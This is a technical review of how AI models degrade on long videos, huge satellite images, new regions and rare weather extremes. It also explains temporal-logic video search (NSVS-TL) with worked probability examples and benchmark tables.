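A benchmark can only reveal a loss of visual evidence if its questions need that evidence. Piercy and colleagues found that a model given no video still scored significantly above chance on all six of their benchmarks, including LVBench and Video-MME-v2. The model may already know the answer, or it may notice that one option looks more plausible than the rest. Because either could produce the same score, the researchers do not conclude that the model memorised the test.

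In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked 115 video benchmarks for such shortcuts. On 35 of them, at least one method that used no video frames scored within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with the video, or beat it. The problem affected 34% of benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, against 19% of older ones. Song and colleagues suspect this is because language models now help write the questions.

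They also tested models on videos with the frames in random order and on videos cut to one continuous tenth of their length. On the 51 benchmarks where they ran both tests, the model kept a median of 96% of its accuracy with shuffled frames and 78% with the shortened video. Some of those correct answers would be lucky guesses. Even so, a system could miss most of an hour-long recording and drop only a few points on such a test. The small declines on popular benchmarks may therefore understate the risk for a user whose question depends on one particular minute or on the order of events.

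Questions can be made harder to answer without the video. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) asks about long first-person recordings, and Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% when given only the questions and options, just below the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen3-8B is fairly small, though, and a frontier model might find clues that it missed. Jahagirdar and colleagues instead filtered existing benchmarks by replacing every frame with a black one and discarding any question that at least two of three models still got right. On the 1,000 questions they kept, where guessing would score about 20%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 40.8% with 128 frames, against 65.5% on the full Video-MME.

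Sound and subtitles also affect accuracy. On Video-MME-v2, Gemini-3-Pro answered 66.1% of questions correctly with sound and 56.8% from the frames alone. In *DataVista*, subtitles cut the accuracy gap between the shortest and longest videos from 6.0 points to 0.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, much as they did for GPT-5. Footage from a camera on a car or a lamp post usually has no narration, so scores obtained with subtitles are a poor guide to how well a model would handle it.

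### More frames and longer context windows

More frames usually help, up to a point that depends on the model. Going from 4 frames to 128 raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Video-MME from 50.0% to 65.5%, but the last doubling added only 2 points. On the filtered questions, the same increase added 19.4 points on videos under five minutes and 9.2 on those of 20 to 60 minutes. Even 128 frames cover a long video sparsely, with one frame every 19 seconds in a forty-minute video compared with one every two seconds in a four-minute video.

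Some models become less accurate when given more frames. InternVL3.5-4B scored highest at 32 frames on the filtered questions. Averaged over the source benchmarks, it beat Qwen3-VL-4B at every frame budget up to 32 but lost to it at 64 and 128. On Video-MME-v2, increasing the budget from 64 to 512 frames raised the largest Qwen3.5 model's score in reasoning mode from 30.6 to 39.1, but the scores of two smaller models in the same family fell by about 2 points.

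Song and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash more broadly, on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. Increasing the number of frames from 32 towards 600 raised the score by at least five points on 18 of them, and on 9 the score was still rising at 600. The extra frames made little difference on the other 12. These results alone don't show whether those questions don't need the extra frames or the model couldn't use them.

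For videos of about an hour, very long context windows seem to have removed much of the old problem. At one frame per second, an hour of video is 3,600 frames, more than a hundred times the 32 that models often received in 2024 and 2025. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 84.1% on LVBench by reading each video in one go. Three systems that search the video step by step scored between 73.7% and 82.3%, but they didn't all use the same underlying model, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

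Even a million-token context window can't hold a full day of video in any detail. At one frame per second, a day is 86,400 frames, which leaves about 12 tokens for each. *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models* (2026) tests two search systems, both built on GPT-6 Luna, on recordings that average 23.6, 51.9 and 105.6 hours. The better system at each length scored 25.6%, 42.1% and 39.3%. Accuracy was lowest on the shortest recordings, so the questions there must have been harder, and we can't calculate a rate of decline from these scores. Still, recordings of a day or more remain difficult for systems built on a 2026 model. The choice of search method also mattered more as the recordings got longer. The system that was 1.6 points behind on the shortest group was 11.8 points ahead on the longest.

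### Patterns in a continuous stream

A monitoring system has to watch a stream that doesn't end, rather than answer questions about a fixed recording. It must report a complex event, which is a pattern made up of simpler ones, as soon as the pattern is complete. Engineers call this online complex event detection. *Scaling Online Complex Event Detection with Synthetic Supervision* (2025), for example, includes a hygiene pattern. A small program called a finite-state machine waits until somebody flushes a toilet, times how long they wash, and returns to its starting state once they have washed for long enough.

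This kind of task separates length from difficulty unusually well, because a longer stream doesn't require more memory. The rule is the same after ten minutes and after ten days, and the program only has to store whether a flush has happened and how much washing has followed. If a neural detector trained on short streams fails on longer ones with the same activities, it probably hasn't learned the rule.

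A network that reads only the last minute of input has no information about a flush 90 seconds ago. *Toward Foundation Models for Online Complex Event Detection in CPS-IoT* (2025) considers state-space models such as Mamba, which update a running summary of the past at each step. In principle, this summary can hold the flush for as long as necessary, but the network has to learn to keep it. If the network had a 0.1% chance of losing the flush in any given second, it would still have it after ten minutes 55% of the time, and after an hour less than 3% of the time.

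There is much less evidence on how neural detectors handle long streams than on how models answer questions about video. *Toward Foundation Models for Online Complex Event Detection in CPS-IoT* notes that most earlier work covers activities over short periods, and that state-space models had rarely been used on noisy sensor data, despite their good results on other long sequences. It also reports that earlier hybrids of neural detectors and logical rules needed a lot of computation. Even a hand-written state machine can fail on long streams, because one false report of a flush puts it in the wrong state until something resets it.

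### Which losses remain in 2026

The steep decline within the first hour seems to be mostly a limit of older or smaller models. Systems with 32 frames processed too little of an hour-long video to answer reliably, and the 2024 test in which GPT-4 deteriorated beyond 1,000 seconds used a model several generations behind current ones. A frontier model that can process an hour of video at one frame per second seems more likely to lose a few points on ordinary questions than 20. This estimate draws on different benchmarks, and a firmer one would need a test that varies only the video's length.

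Even at one frame per second, a model can miss very brief events. Questions that require a running record also remain hard. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) reports that a video agent got 91% of spatial reasoning questions right, but 60% of counting questions and 42% of questions about changes of state, even though it inspected frames most intensively for the types of question it did worst on. These figures aren't split by video length, but a longer recording gives a system more objects to count and more changes to follow.

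The largest remaining problem is footage too long for any context window. A small 2026 model lost 12 to 13 points on ten hours of video when its frame budget stayed fixed. Footage of a day or more requires some form of search, and even systems built on GPT-6 Luna answered fewer than half of the questions about it correctly.

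## What happens with larger images, new regions and later years?

VLMs still do badly on very large aerial and satellite images. On the main benchmark, people answer more than 90% of the questions correctly, while the best model in a July 2026 survey averages 57.4%. Image size explains only part of the models' poor performance. Models built for satellite data do about 20% worse when the place, period or sensor changes, though the drop varies a lot from task to task.

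### Very large images

The benchmark, *XLRS-Bench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), has 1,400 images that average 8,500 by 8,500 pixels. Trained annotators wrote 32,389 multiple-choice questions about them, ranging from the colour of a single object to the best route between two places. As a human baseline, two groups of people answered 30 questions of each type. They often needed to zoom in, but their accuracy was consistently above 90%.

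The first VLMs scored far below that. CogVLM2 did best in English, with 39.8%, and GPT-4o scored 32.2%. Guessing would score about 25% on most question types. The table gives some later results, which the survey *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) took from papers on two specialised models, GeoEyes and ScaleEarth.

| Task in XLRS-Bench (% correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-8B | ScaleEarth |
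|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting across the whole image | 24.3 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 41.7 |
| Counting in one part | 31.5 | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.3 |
| Land use of the whole image | 16.8 | 17.0 | 26.0 | 44.8 |
| Land use of one part | 64.0 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| Position of one object relative to another | 32.4 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 39.7 |
| Planning a route | 41.2 | 52.0 | 37.0 | 57.3 |
| Spotting anomalies | 72.1 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
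| Average of all 13 tasks | 38.1 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 57.4 |

GPT-4o's average is 38.1% in the survey but 32.2% in the original paper, although its scores on the individual tasks are the same. The original average gives each question equal weight, so the two largest tasks (naming an object's category and its colour) make up 56% of it. The survey's average gives each task equal weight. Anyone who compares an old average with a new one could mistake this difference for progress.

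The survey also warns that the strongest models came out after the benchmark, and that some of the benchmark's images come from public datasets. A few models may therefore have trained on those images, though the survey reports no sign that they trained on the answers. Commercial models newer than GPT-5.2 could do better than any in the table.

The counting rows come closest to showing that accuracy falls as the area grows. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered half of the counting questions about one part of an image but only 21.7% of those about the whole image, which is no better than guessing. However, a whole image usually contains more objects, so these questions would be harder even for a model that saw every detail. The two land-use rows are not a fair comparison, because a question about the whole image can have several correct options and the model has to choose exactly the right set.

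A large image doesn't necessarily show a large area. *RS-OPSD* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses French photographs 10,000 pixels wide, in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres, and Swiss ones of about the same pixel width, in which each pixel covers 10 centimetres. The French photographs are 5 kilometres across and the Swiss ones about 1 kilometre, so a French photograph shows about 25 times the area. If a benchmark reports only the number of pixels, readers can't tell whether a larger image covers more ground or shows finer detail.

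### How much of the difficulty comes from size

To test how much image size matters, the same team collected 6,750 questions about such photographs and marked the part of the image that each answer depends on, which averaged about 1% of the area. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 63.9% of the questions correctly from the full image and 69.9% from the marked part alone.

Cropping removes the need to search and most of the loss of detail from shrinking, so the two together lower accuracy by about six points. Even with the right part of the image, the model got 30% of the questions wrong. The true drop may be larger for questions about small objects, because the set also includes questions about routes and land use, where a tight crop removes information that the model needs.

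In practice, a person or a program has to find the right part of the image first. Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid this step by changing the training. They gave one copy of the model, the teacher, the full image and a crop of the right part, and gave another copy, the student, only the full image. They then trained the student to give answers closer to the teacher's. A simple version of this method raised the average score from 40.8% to 45.2%, but ordinary training on the same questions reached 45.7%.

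The simple version did poorly partly because the teacher was often wrong. The team then gave the teacher a wider view around the crop and discarded its guidance wherever it conflicted with the known answer. This version beat the strongest competing model on XLRS-Bench by 1.6 points. Some of its training photographs came from two French collections that XLRS-Bench also uses, so familiar scenery may account for part of the gain.

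Image size also explains little of the worst result on XLRS-Bench, where every model scored below 1% at drawing a box around a described object. Some of the objects were only 5 to 10 pixels wide and almost vanished when the models shrank the image. But GPT-4V also did badly at this task on images just 512 pixels wide, scoring 5.1% on a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite.

Some of the better scores hardly depend on the images. Dang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Ultra-High-Resolution Remote Sensing MLLMs*, gave the reasoning questions from XLRS-Bench to Qwen3-8B, a language model that can't process images. It scored 51.6%, higher than the 45.2% GPT-4o scored with the images. On one of these tasks, language models without images reached 77%, about the same as GPT-5.2's 76% with them.

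Dang and colleagues built a replacement called RSHR-Bench, which has 5,329 images of up to about 300 million pixels each. They removed or rewrote questions that a language model could answer without the image. All fourteen models they tested did poorly on each of the benchmark's four types of task, which include describing a whole image and answering questions.

Training a model for large images can also make it worse at other tasks. GeoLLaVA-8K averaged 51.5% on XLRS-Bench, ahead of GPT-5.2. On LHRS-Bench, a set of varied questions about Google Earth images, it scored 35.1%, while GPT-4o scored 67.8%. When the survey's researchers asked GeoLLaVA-8K for the coordinates of a swimming pool, it answered "A". They blame its narrow training, which prepared it for a particular question format.

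### Holding out a region or a year

To find out whether a model works somewhere new, researchers have to test it on places they left out of its training. *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World* (2025) recommends withholding whole regions or countries, and running a separate test that withholds the most recent year. It also suggests adding labelled examples from the new place a few at a time to see how many the model needs to become accurate there.

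*WILDS* (2021), by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, was an early benchmark of this kind. One of its tasks is to identify land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. A standard network classified 53.0% of the later images correctly, but only 32.3% of those from Africa, the worst region. *Wild-Time* (2022), by Yao and colleagues, extended tests on later years to other kinds of data, such as news articles and medical records, and found an average drop in performance of 20%.

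A failure in a region with little data barely changes the average, as with the rare bicycles in Jha's example. If 5% of the test images come from one region, a 20-point drop there lowers the average by only one point.

A random split between training and test data also hides the problem. Suppose a wheat field covers 900 pixels of a satellite image, and a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the image's pixels to training and the rest to testing. About 720 of the field's pixels go into training and 180 into the test. A network can classify those 180 correctly by learning the exact shade of this field on this day, which would not help it recognise wheat anywhere else.

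If 95% of the test pixels come from fields that also appear in training, and the network gets 99% of those right but only 70% of the others, its measured accuracy would be about 98%. In a country where all the fields are new, it would be closer to 70%. Putting all of a field's pixels in either the training set or the test set removes the most obvious leak. But neighbouring fields still share soil, weather and farming habits, so a fair test of transfer to a new region has to withhold that whole region from training.

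### Models trained on images from the whole planet

A geospatial foundation model is a network that developers first train on huge numbers of unlabeled satellite images. Users then adapt it to a task such as mapping crops. Because the first stage can cover the whole planet, developers hope the model will work in places where nobody has collected labels.

Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MMEarth-Bench* by adapting eight pretrained models to five tasks, using labels from everywhere except Africa. The tasks were to predict biomass (the amount of plant material above ground), three soil properties, and which mammal species live in an area. The researchers then compared accuracy on African sites with accuracy on random sites elsewhere.

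All eight models did worse in Africa on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, biomass, they did about as well there as elsewhere, even without any labels from Africa. This may be because the biomass labels all come from a single NASA instrument in orbit, while the soil labels come from field measurements that may be less consistent between countries.

The researchers also trained a network from scratch on all 12 kinds of data in the benchmark, which include radar, elevation and rainfall as well as ordinary images. This network ranked first on the random sites and fourth in Africa, so global pretraining gave less of an advantage than might be expected. Extra kinds of data sometimes made the soil estimates for Africa worse. For example, a network may learn a relationship between rainfall and soil that holds only in the regions it trained on.

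Gordon and colleagues propose a partial remedy that needs no labels from the new region. Before making a prediction, the network trains briefly on the new sites by reconstructing data already available for them, such as elevation and land cover. This improved average results on every task, both in Africa and elsewhere. But for biomass and two of the soil properties, the benefit in Africa almost disappeared at the rarest values. The networks still underestimated the highest values, which matter most to someone looking for dense forest.

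Africa is only one held-out region. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks and five types of shift, including changes of place, period, scale and sensor. The models did around 20% worse on the unfamiliar data, whatever their size or training method. They were about as robust as general-purpose vision models and networks trained only on labelled data. No model was the most robust to more than two of the five types of shift, so a model that does well on new regions may not do well with a new sensor.

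Published rankings are a poor guide to which model to use in a new place. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) simulated changes in the images that a satellite might deliver, and most of these changes substantially altered the model rankings. Even when the images don't change, many of the differences between models are too small to trust. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) audited 152 papers and found 47 cases in which papers reported scores at least five points apart for what appeared to be the same model and benchmark, including 18 in which the scores were at least ten points apart.

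The leading models look similar when compared more fairly. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) ran 100 models under fixed settings. For pairs of the ten best classification models, the 95% confidence intervals on a single dataset overlapped 73% of the time. Models that used more computation were not reliably better at labelling images pixel by pixel.

### Knowing in advance where a model will fail

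Users can get some warning before they rely on a model in a new region. *OT on the Map* (Zhang, Betti and colleagues, 2026) uses optimal transport to calculate how different two regions are. If each region's data were a set of piles of earth, the distance between the regions would be the least work needed to rearrange one set into the other. Larger distances predicted worse performance when a model trained in one region was used in the other. The method can give a rough estimate even before anyone has labelled data for the task.

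Another approach is to train a second network to flag unfamiliar images. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) describes a land-cover model that had learned nine categories but not forest, and then received only images of forest. It could not label them correctly, but the second network identified unfamiliar images with 93% accuracy. Users would then know which results to check, though the second network would not correct them.

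The same paper describes a network that learned to detect buildings from images of Hurricane Matthew and was then tested on images of an earthquake in Mexico. Its accuracy was 76.9%, but it scored 62.5% on a stricter measure, which divides the area where the prediction and the truth agree on a category by the area that either assigns to it. Accuracy can be higher in such tests because it also counts the empty ground that the network correctly leaves unmarked.

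### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test of rare conditions, because researchers can remove those conditions from the training data. An AI weather model is a network that learns from decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the coming hours and days. Physics-based models instead calculate these changes from equations for air, heat and moisture.

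In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. One version used the full record from 1979 to 2015, and another used the same record without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five categories. They tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

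The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed any difference. But the version trained without strong storms could not extrapolate from weaker cyclones, and its forecasts of the Category 5 storms were inaccurate.

Other versions were trained without the strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, and they still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there. Knowledge of strong storms therefore transferred from one ocean to another, while knowledge of weak storms did not transfer to strong ones. This is fairly encouraging for users in regions with little data, provided that similar events have happened elsewhere.

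A follow-up by Sun's group examined the 2024 storm in Dubai, where the rainfall was about twice the highest in the training data for that region. The AI model GraphCast forecast it accurately eight days ahead, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other parts of the world. The usual claim that neural networks can't go beyond their training data is therefore too simple, since they can sometimes forecast an event that is unprecedented in one region after training on comparable events elsewhere.

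Storms can also move in unusual ways. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, another AI model, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted their paths better overall than physics-based models, but it did poorly on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Its good average accuracy hid these failures, which could lead the wrong coast to prepare for a storm.

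More recent models have done better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 tropical cyclones. These models produce a range of possible forecasts with probabilities, and the evaluation scored how well those probabilities matched what happened. The versions that forecasters can run on live data outperformed a leading physics-based system, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than worldwide. That counts against the idea that AI models become more accurate on ordinary days by becoming less accurate on dangerous ones.

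This result doesn't contradict the removal experiment, because these models' training data still included strong cyclones. A new cyclone is much easier to forecast if the model has trained on others of similar strength. For events beyond anything on record, physics-based models still seem safer. *Physics-Based Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (2026), by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, found that physics-based models forecast record heat, cold and wind better than several leading AI models did.

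### Closed streets in Manhattan

A model can also fail in a familiar place when one detail changes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a sequence of turns between a start and a destination. The networks received no map or images, so any errors had to come from how they kept track of the route.

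Nearly all of the routes were valid on ordinary journeys. The researchers then introduced detours like those a closed street would force on a driver. According to Vafa, closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Such a large loss from a small change is brittleness in the sense used here. Networks trained on random walks coped better than those trained on the shortest routes, probably because they had met a wider range of turns.

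The team also reconstructed the street map that the networks' answers implied. It looked little like Manhattan and included streets that don't exist. In a related test, they compared routes that end at the same junction. The possible next turns should be the same whichever way the taxi arrived, but the networks often treated them as different. These errors had been hidden because the networks gave good directions on familiar journeys.

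Later work complicates the conclusion that the networks had no proper map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) points out that a map reconstructed from a network's answers can be wrong either because the network's internal map is wrong or because the network loses track of the taxi's position on a correct map. When the researchers examined a network's internal signals instead of its answers, they found that it represented the junctions and connecting streets accurately. This suggests that the errors came from locating the taxi on the map or choosing its next turn.

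*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reran the taxi test with 48-layer networks, compared with 12 layers in Vafa and colleagues' smaller network. Adding layers improved performance substantially, but widening them hardly helped. Deeper networks are known to be better at tracking a changing position, so this fits the view that tracking was the weak point. The new test left out journeys that needed longer planning than the training rides, so its scores are hard to compare with the original ones.

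Adding a correct explicit map should help if the network's own map is wrong. But if the network has a good map and loses track of its position, another map won't be enough, and it needs a more reliable way to update its position after every turn.

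## How does a neuro-symbolic system find a sequence of events in a long video?

A neuro-symbolic system looks in every frame for each thing the query mentions, turns the detections into probabilities, and calculates how likely it is that they follow the required order. NSVS-TL (Neuro-Symbolic Video Search with Temporal Logic), the 2024 system by Choi and colleagues, works this way. On driving footage, it found multi-event scenes more accurately than GPT-4, which was given written lists of detections. But the choice of detector affected accuracy far more than the choice between logic and GPT-4. The evidence that NSVS-TL's results stay steady on long videos comes from a test of one simple pattern.

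### Writing the query as a formula

The query has to be split into propositions that a detector can check in a single frame. To find the "I'm flying" scene in *Titanic*, about five minutes of a film that lasts more than three hours, Choi and colleagues use "man hugging woman", "ship on the sea" and "kiss". Temporal logic then states how the propositions must follow one another. Its main operators are:

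- Always p (written □p): p is true in this frame and in every later one.
- Eventually p (◇p): p is true in this frame or in at least one later frame.
- p until q (p U q): q is true in this frame or a later one, and p is true in every frame from this one up to that point.

*LogSTOP* (Khare, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses these standard definitions for a related method. Choi and colleagues add to "until" the requirement that q stay true in all later frames. Under their definition, a video in which the pedestrian crosses the road and leaves would not match "car until pedestrian". Under the standard definition, which the examples below use, the pedestrian only has to appear once.

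In this notation, the school-zone query introduced earlier is:

(SchoolZoneSign ∧ Children) U ¬SchoolZoneSign

Suppose the sign and the children are visible in frames 1 to 9, and the sign is gone in frame 10. The formula is true at frame 1. If the children go out of view in frame 8 while the sign is still visible, the formula is false at frame 1, although the engineer would probably still want that scene. The formula is also true at any frame without a sign, such as one showing an empty motorway, because the condition after "until" already holds. NSVS-TL avoids such matches by starting its automaton only at a frame where it detects both the sign and the children.

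Even experts can get these formulas wrong. Choi and colleagues give a second example, in which the aim is to find children in a school zone before any adult arrives:

(SchoolZoneSign ∧ Children) U ¬Adults

Under the standard definition, a frame without adults satisfies this formula immediately, even if it has no children in it. The formula (SchoolZoneSign ∧ Children ∧ ¬Adults) U Adults fits the description better. A model checker will process either formula correctly, so a translation mistake produces wrong results even when every detection is right. Later systems often leave the translation to a language model; *RT-NeuS*, for example, uses GPT-4o.

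### Turning detections into probabilities

A detector's confidence scores may be poorly calibrated, so Choi and colleagues convert them with a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1:

z(c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − c₀)))

Here c is the raw confidence, c₀ is the confidence that becomes 0.5, and k sets how steep the curve is. The team fits k and c₀ separately for each detector and chooses a lower and an upper cut-off by experiment. Any confidence below the lower cut-off becomes 0, any above the upper one becomes 1, and the curve applies only in between. For example, with k = 10, c₀ = 0.5 and cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75, a raw confidence of 0.6 would become 0.73, 0.2 would become 0, and 0.8 would become 1.

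The system then discards frames irrelevant to the query. Presumably it keeps a frame if at least one proposition scores above zero. The rule printed in the paper requires every proposition to score above zero, but that can't be the intended rule, because it would discard a frame with children and no sign, which the paper's own diagram keeps. It would also discard most of a scene in which a car is visible until a pedestrian appears. A further check applies the formula's "and", "or" and "not" to each frame, but keeps any frame with a proposition that a temporal operator covers, since that frame may matter to the order of events.

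Discarding frames can change which sequences match a query. Suppose a car is visible for ten seconds, the road is empty for a minute, and then a pedestrian appears. The full sequence doesn't satisfy "car until pedestrian", because the car disappears before the pedestrian arrives. If the system removes the empty frames, the last car frame sits next to the first pedestrian frame, and the sequence satisfies the query. Removing frames helps when the detector briefly misses a car, because it closes the gap, but the system can't distinguish a missed detection from a real gap.

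### The video automaton

For each frame it keeps, NSVS-TL creates one state for every combination of true and false propositions. In their conference slides, Choi and colleagues use a frame with a 0.40 probability of a dog and a 0.60 probability of a cat. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.24 for both animals, 0.16 for only a dog, 0.36 for only a cat and 0.24 for neither.

This multiplication assumes the two detections are independent, which is often wrong. If the frame shows one animal and the detector can't tell which kind it is, "both" and "neither" should each have a probability near zero, but the calculation gives them a combined probability of 0.48.

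The automaton links every state of one frame to every possible state of the next. Each link carries the probability of the state it leads to, calculated only from the new frame. A car in one frame therefore doesn't raise the probability of a car in the next, which is the same weakness DARPA saw in machine learning.

Each path through the automaton is one possible version of what happened in the video. Model checking computes the total probability of the paths that satisfy the formula. NSVS-TL uses a program called Storm for this and writes the query in probabilistic computation tree logic, which lets the user set a minimum probability. For instance, the query might require "car until pedestrian" to have a probability above 0.5.

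The system repeats the check as it adds frames. When the formula is satisfied, the system saves the automaton's frames as a scene, empties the automaton and continues from the next frame. In the school-zone example, it saves the scene when the car leaves the zone.

### "Car until pedestrian" over three frames

A small example shows how to calculate the probability without listing every path. Let a(t) be the probability that a car is visible in frame t, b(t) the probability that a pedestrian is visible, and P(t) the probability that "car until pedestrian" holds from frame t onwards. There are two ways for it to hold. Either a pedestrian is visible now, or there is no pedestrian yet, a car is visible, and the formula holds from the next frame. So:

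P(t) = b(t) + (1 − b(t)) × a(t) × P(t+1)

The calculation starts at the last frame and works backwards. P is 0 after the last frame because no frames remain in which a pedestrian could appear.

| Frame | Car, a(t) | Pedestrian, b(t) | Calculation | P(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.90 | 0.776 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.776 | 0.729 |

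The probability for the whole clip is about 0.73. Of this, 0.10 comes from the chance that a pedestrian is present in frame 1, 0.16 from the chance that one first appears in frame 2, and 0.47 from the chance that one first appears in frame 3. If the query requires a probability above 0.5, the clip is a match.

With two propositions there are four states per frame, so these three frames have 64 possible paths, but the backward calculation takes only three steps. For an hour of video at three frames per second, the number of paths would have more than 6,000 digits, but the calculation would take 10,800 steps. Khare and colleagues use a recursion of this kind for all their formulas, and it doesn't need a state for every combination of propositions. The amount of computation grows with the length of the video times the length of the formula.

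### Small doubts multiply

Logic alone doesn't solve the problem of length. In the example, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.73 as the calculation takes in more frames, because the car could be missing from any of them. If a rule requires a car to be "always" present, and each frame independently shows one with probability 0.99, the probability that 100 frames all show a car is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. At three frames per second, the probability drops below 0.5 after 69 frames, or 23 seconds. Keeping it above 0.5 for an hour would require a probability of about 0.99994 per frame.

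With "eventually", the error goes the other way, toward false matches. If no pedestrian ever appears but the detector gives each frame a 1% probability of containing one, the combined probability that one appears somewhere in 100 frames is 63%. "Until" has both weaknesses, because the first event has to persist and the second only has to occur once. Longer videos therefore produce misses for some queries and false matches for others.

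This is partly a result of assuming that errors in different frames are independent. Suppose the 1% doubt is about whether a vehicle is a car or a van. The same vehicle appears in all 100 frames, so the detector is either right in all of them or wrong in all of them, and the probability of "always car" should be 0.99 instead of 0.37. In real footage, some errors last for many frames and others affect only one, so the correct probability is usually between these two values.

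The upper cut-off in NSVS-TL counters the decline. If it raises every confidence of 0.99 to 1, the probability is 1 whether there are 100 frames or 10,000. However, a user can then no longer see that the detections were uncertain. In the worked example, cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75 change the car probabilities in frames 1 and 2 to 1, the pedestrian probabilities in those frames to 0, and the pedestrian probability in frame 3 to 1. The match is still probably right, but the result for the clip is now 1 instead of 0.73.

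The upper cut-off also turns the detector's confident mistakes into certainties. If the detector confidently mistakes a statue for a pedestrian, b(t) becomes 1 and "until" is complete at that frame, whatever the later frames show. The lower cut-off has a similar effect on "always". If a bus hides the car in one frame, that frame can set the whole product to 0, unless the filter has already removed it.

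Khare and colleagues try to keep the detector's uncertainty and manage it in two other ways. First, they average the confidences within short windows, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.63, reasoning that a car can't vanish for a single frame. Second, they adjust the threshold to the length of the clip. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, six frames at 0.9 satisfy "always car" (0.9⁶ = 0.53) but seven do not (0.9⁷ = 0.48). Their method lowers the threshold to the score that a detector with 0.5 confidence in every frame would get, if that is below 0.5. For seven frames the threshold becomes 0.5⁷, or 0.008, so the clip with a score of 0.48 passes easily.

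But this pass mark can be too lenient. Without the averaging, a 100-frame clip where the car scores 0.9 in 90 frames and 0.1 in the other ten would still pass, so "always" would mean something closer to "mostly". The two adjustments made only a small difference in tests. Accuracy was 79% with both, 77% without averaging and 76% with the fixed pass mark, though no clip had more than 50 frames.

Another approach is to use the lowest confidence in any frame as the score for "always", which avoids multiplication. But a clip with one bad frame then gets the same score as a clip in which every frame is equally bad. When Khare and colleagues used this rule to rank videos, a standard measure of ranking quality fell from 0.64 to 0.52.

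### The detector matters more than the reasoner

Choi and colleagues measure success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of returned frames that belong to the scene, with recall, the share of the scene's frames that the system returns. On the driving datasets Waymo and NuScenes, using logic improved the F1 score for complex events by 9–15% compared with GPT-4. Both approaches did reasonably well on queries about a single event, such as "always A" or "eventually A", but logic did better when a query involved two or three events.

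The choice of detector made a much larger difference, as the F1 scores below show. Every row uses the same logic. YOLOv8n, YOLOv8m and YOLOv8x are small, medium and large versions of one detector. The stitched videos are the synthetic ones made from photographs.

| Detector | Stitched, A until B | Stitched, A and B until C | Waymo, A until B | Waymo, A and B until C | NuScenes, A until B | NuScenes, A and B until C |
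|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

On Waymo's "A until B" queries, the score ranges from 0.20 to 0.83. That spread is several times the 9–15% gain from replacing GPT-4 with logic, whether the gain is in percentage points or relative. A team with a weak detector would do better to improve it before working on the reasoning.

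The stitched videos are also a poor guide for choosing a detector. On "A and B until C", YOLOv8x scores 0.06 higher than Mask R-CNN on the stitched videos but 0.42 lower on Waymo. Real traffic includes distant, blurred and partly hidden objects, whereas people usually photograph subjects that are easy to see.

### How far the length test goes

The main evidence that NSVS-TL copes with long videos is the "A until B" length test described earlier. Its performance stayed steady on videos of up to 2,400 seconds, while GPT-4's declined sharply from about 1,000 seconds. There are several reasons to expect the system to do worse on ordinary footage.

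The pattern is about the easiest to extend, because a program only has to remember whether A has held so far. If the scene fills the whole video, as Choi and colleagues' description implies, a program that returned every frame without analyzing any would also get a near-perfect score. A harder test would put a short scene in an hour of unrelated footage containing several near-matches, such as a car that disappears before the pedestrian arrives.

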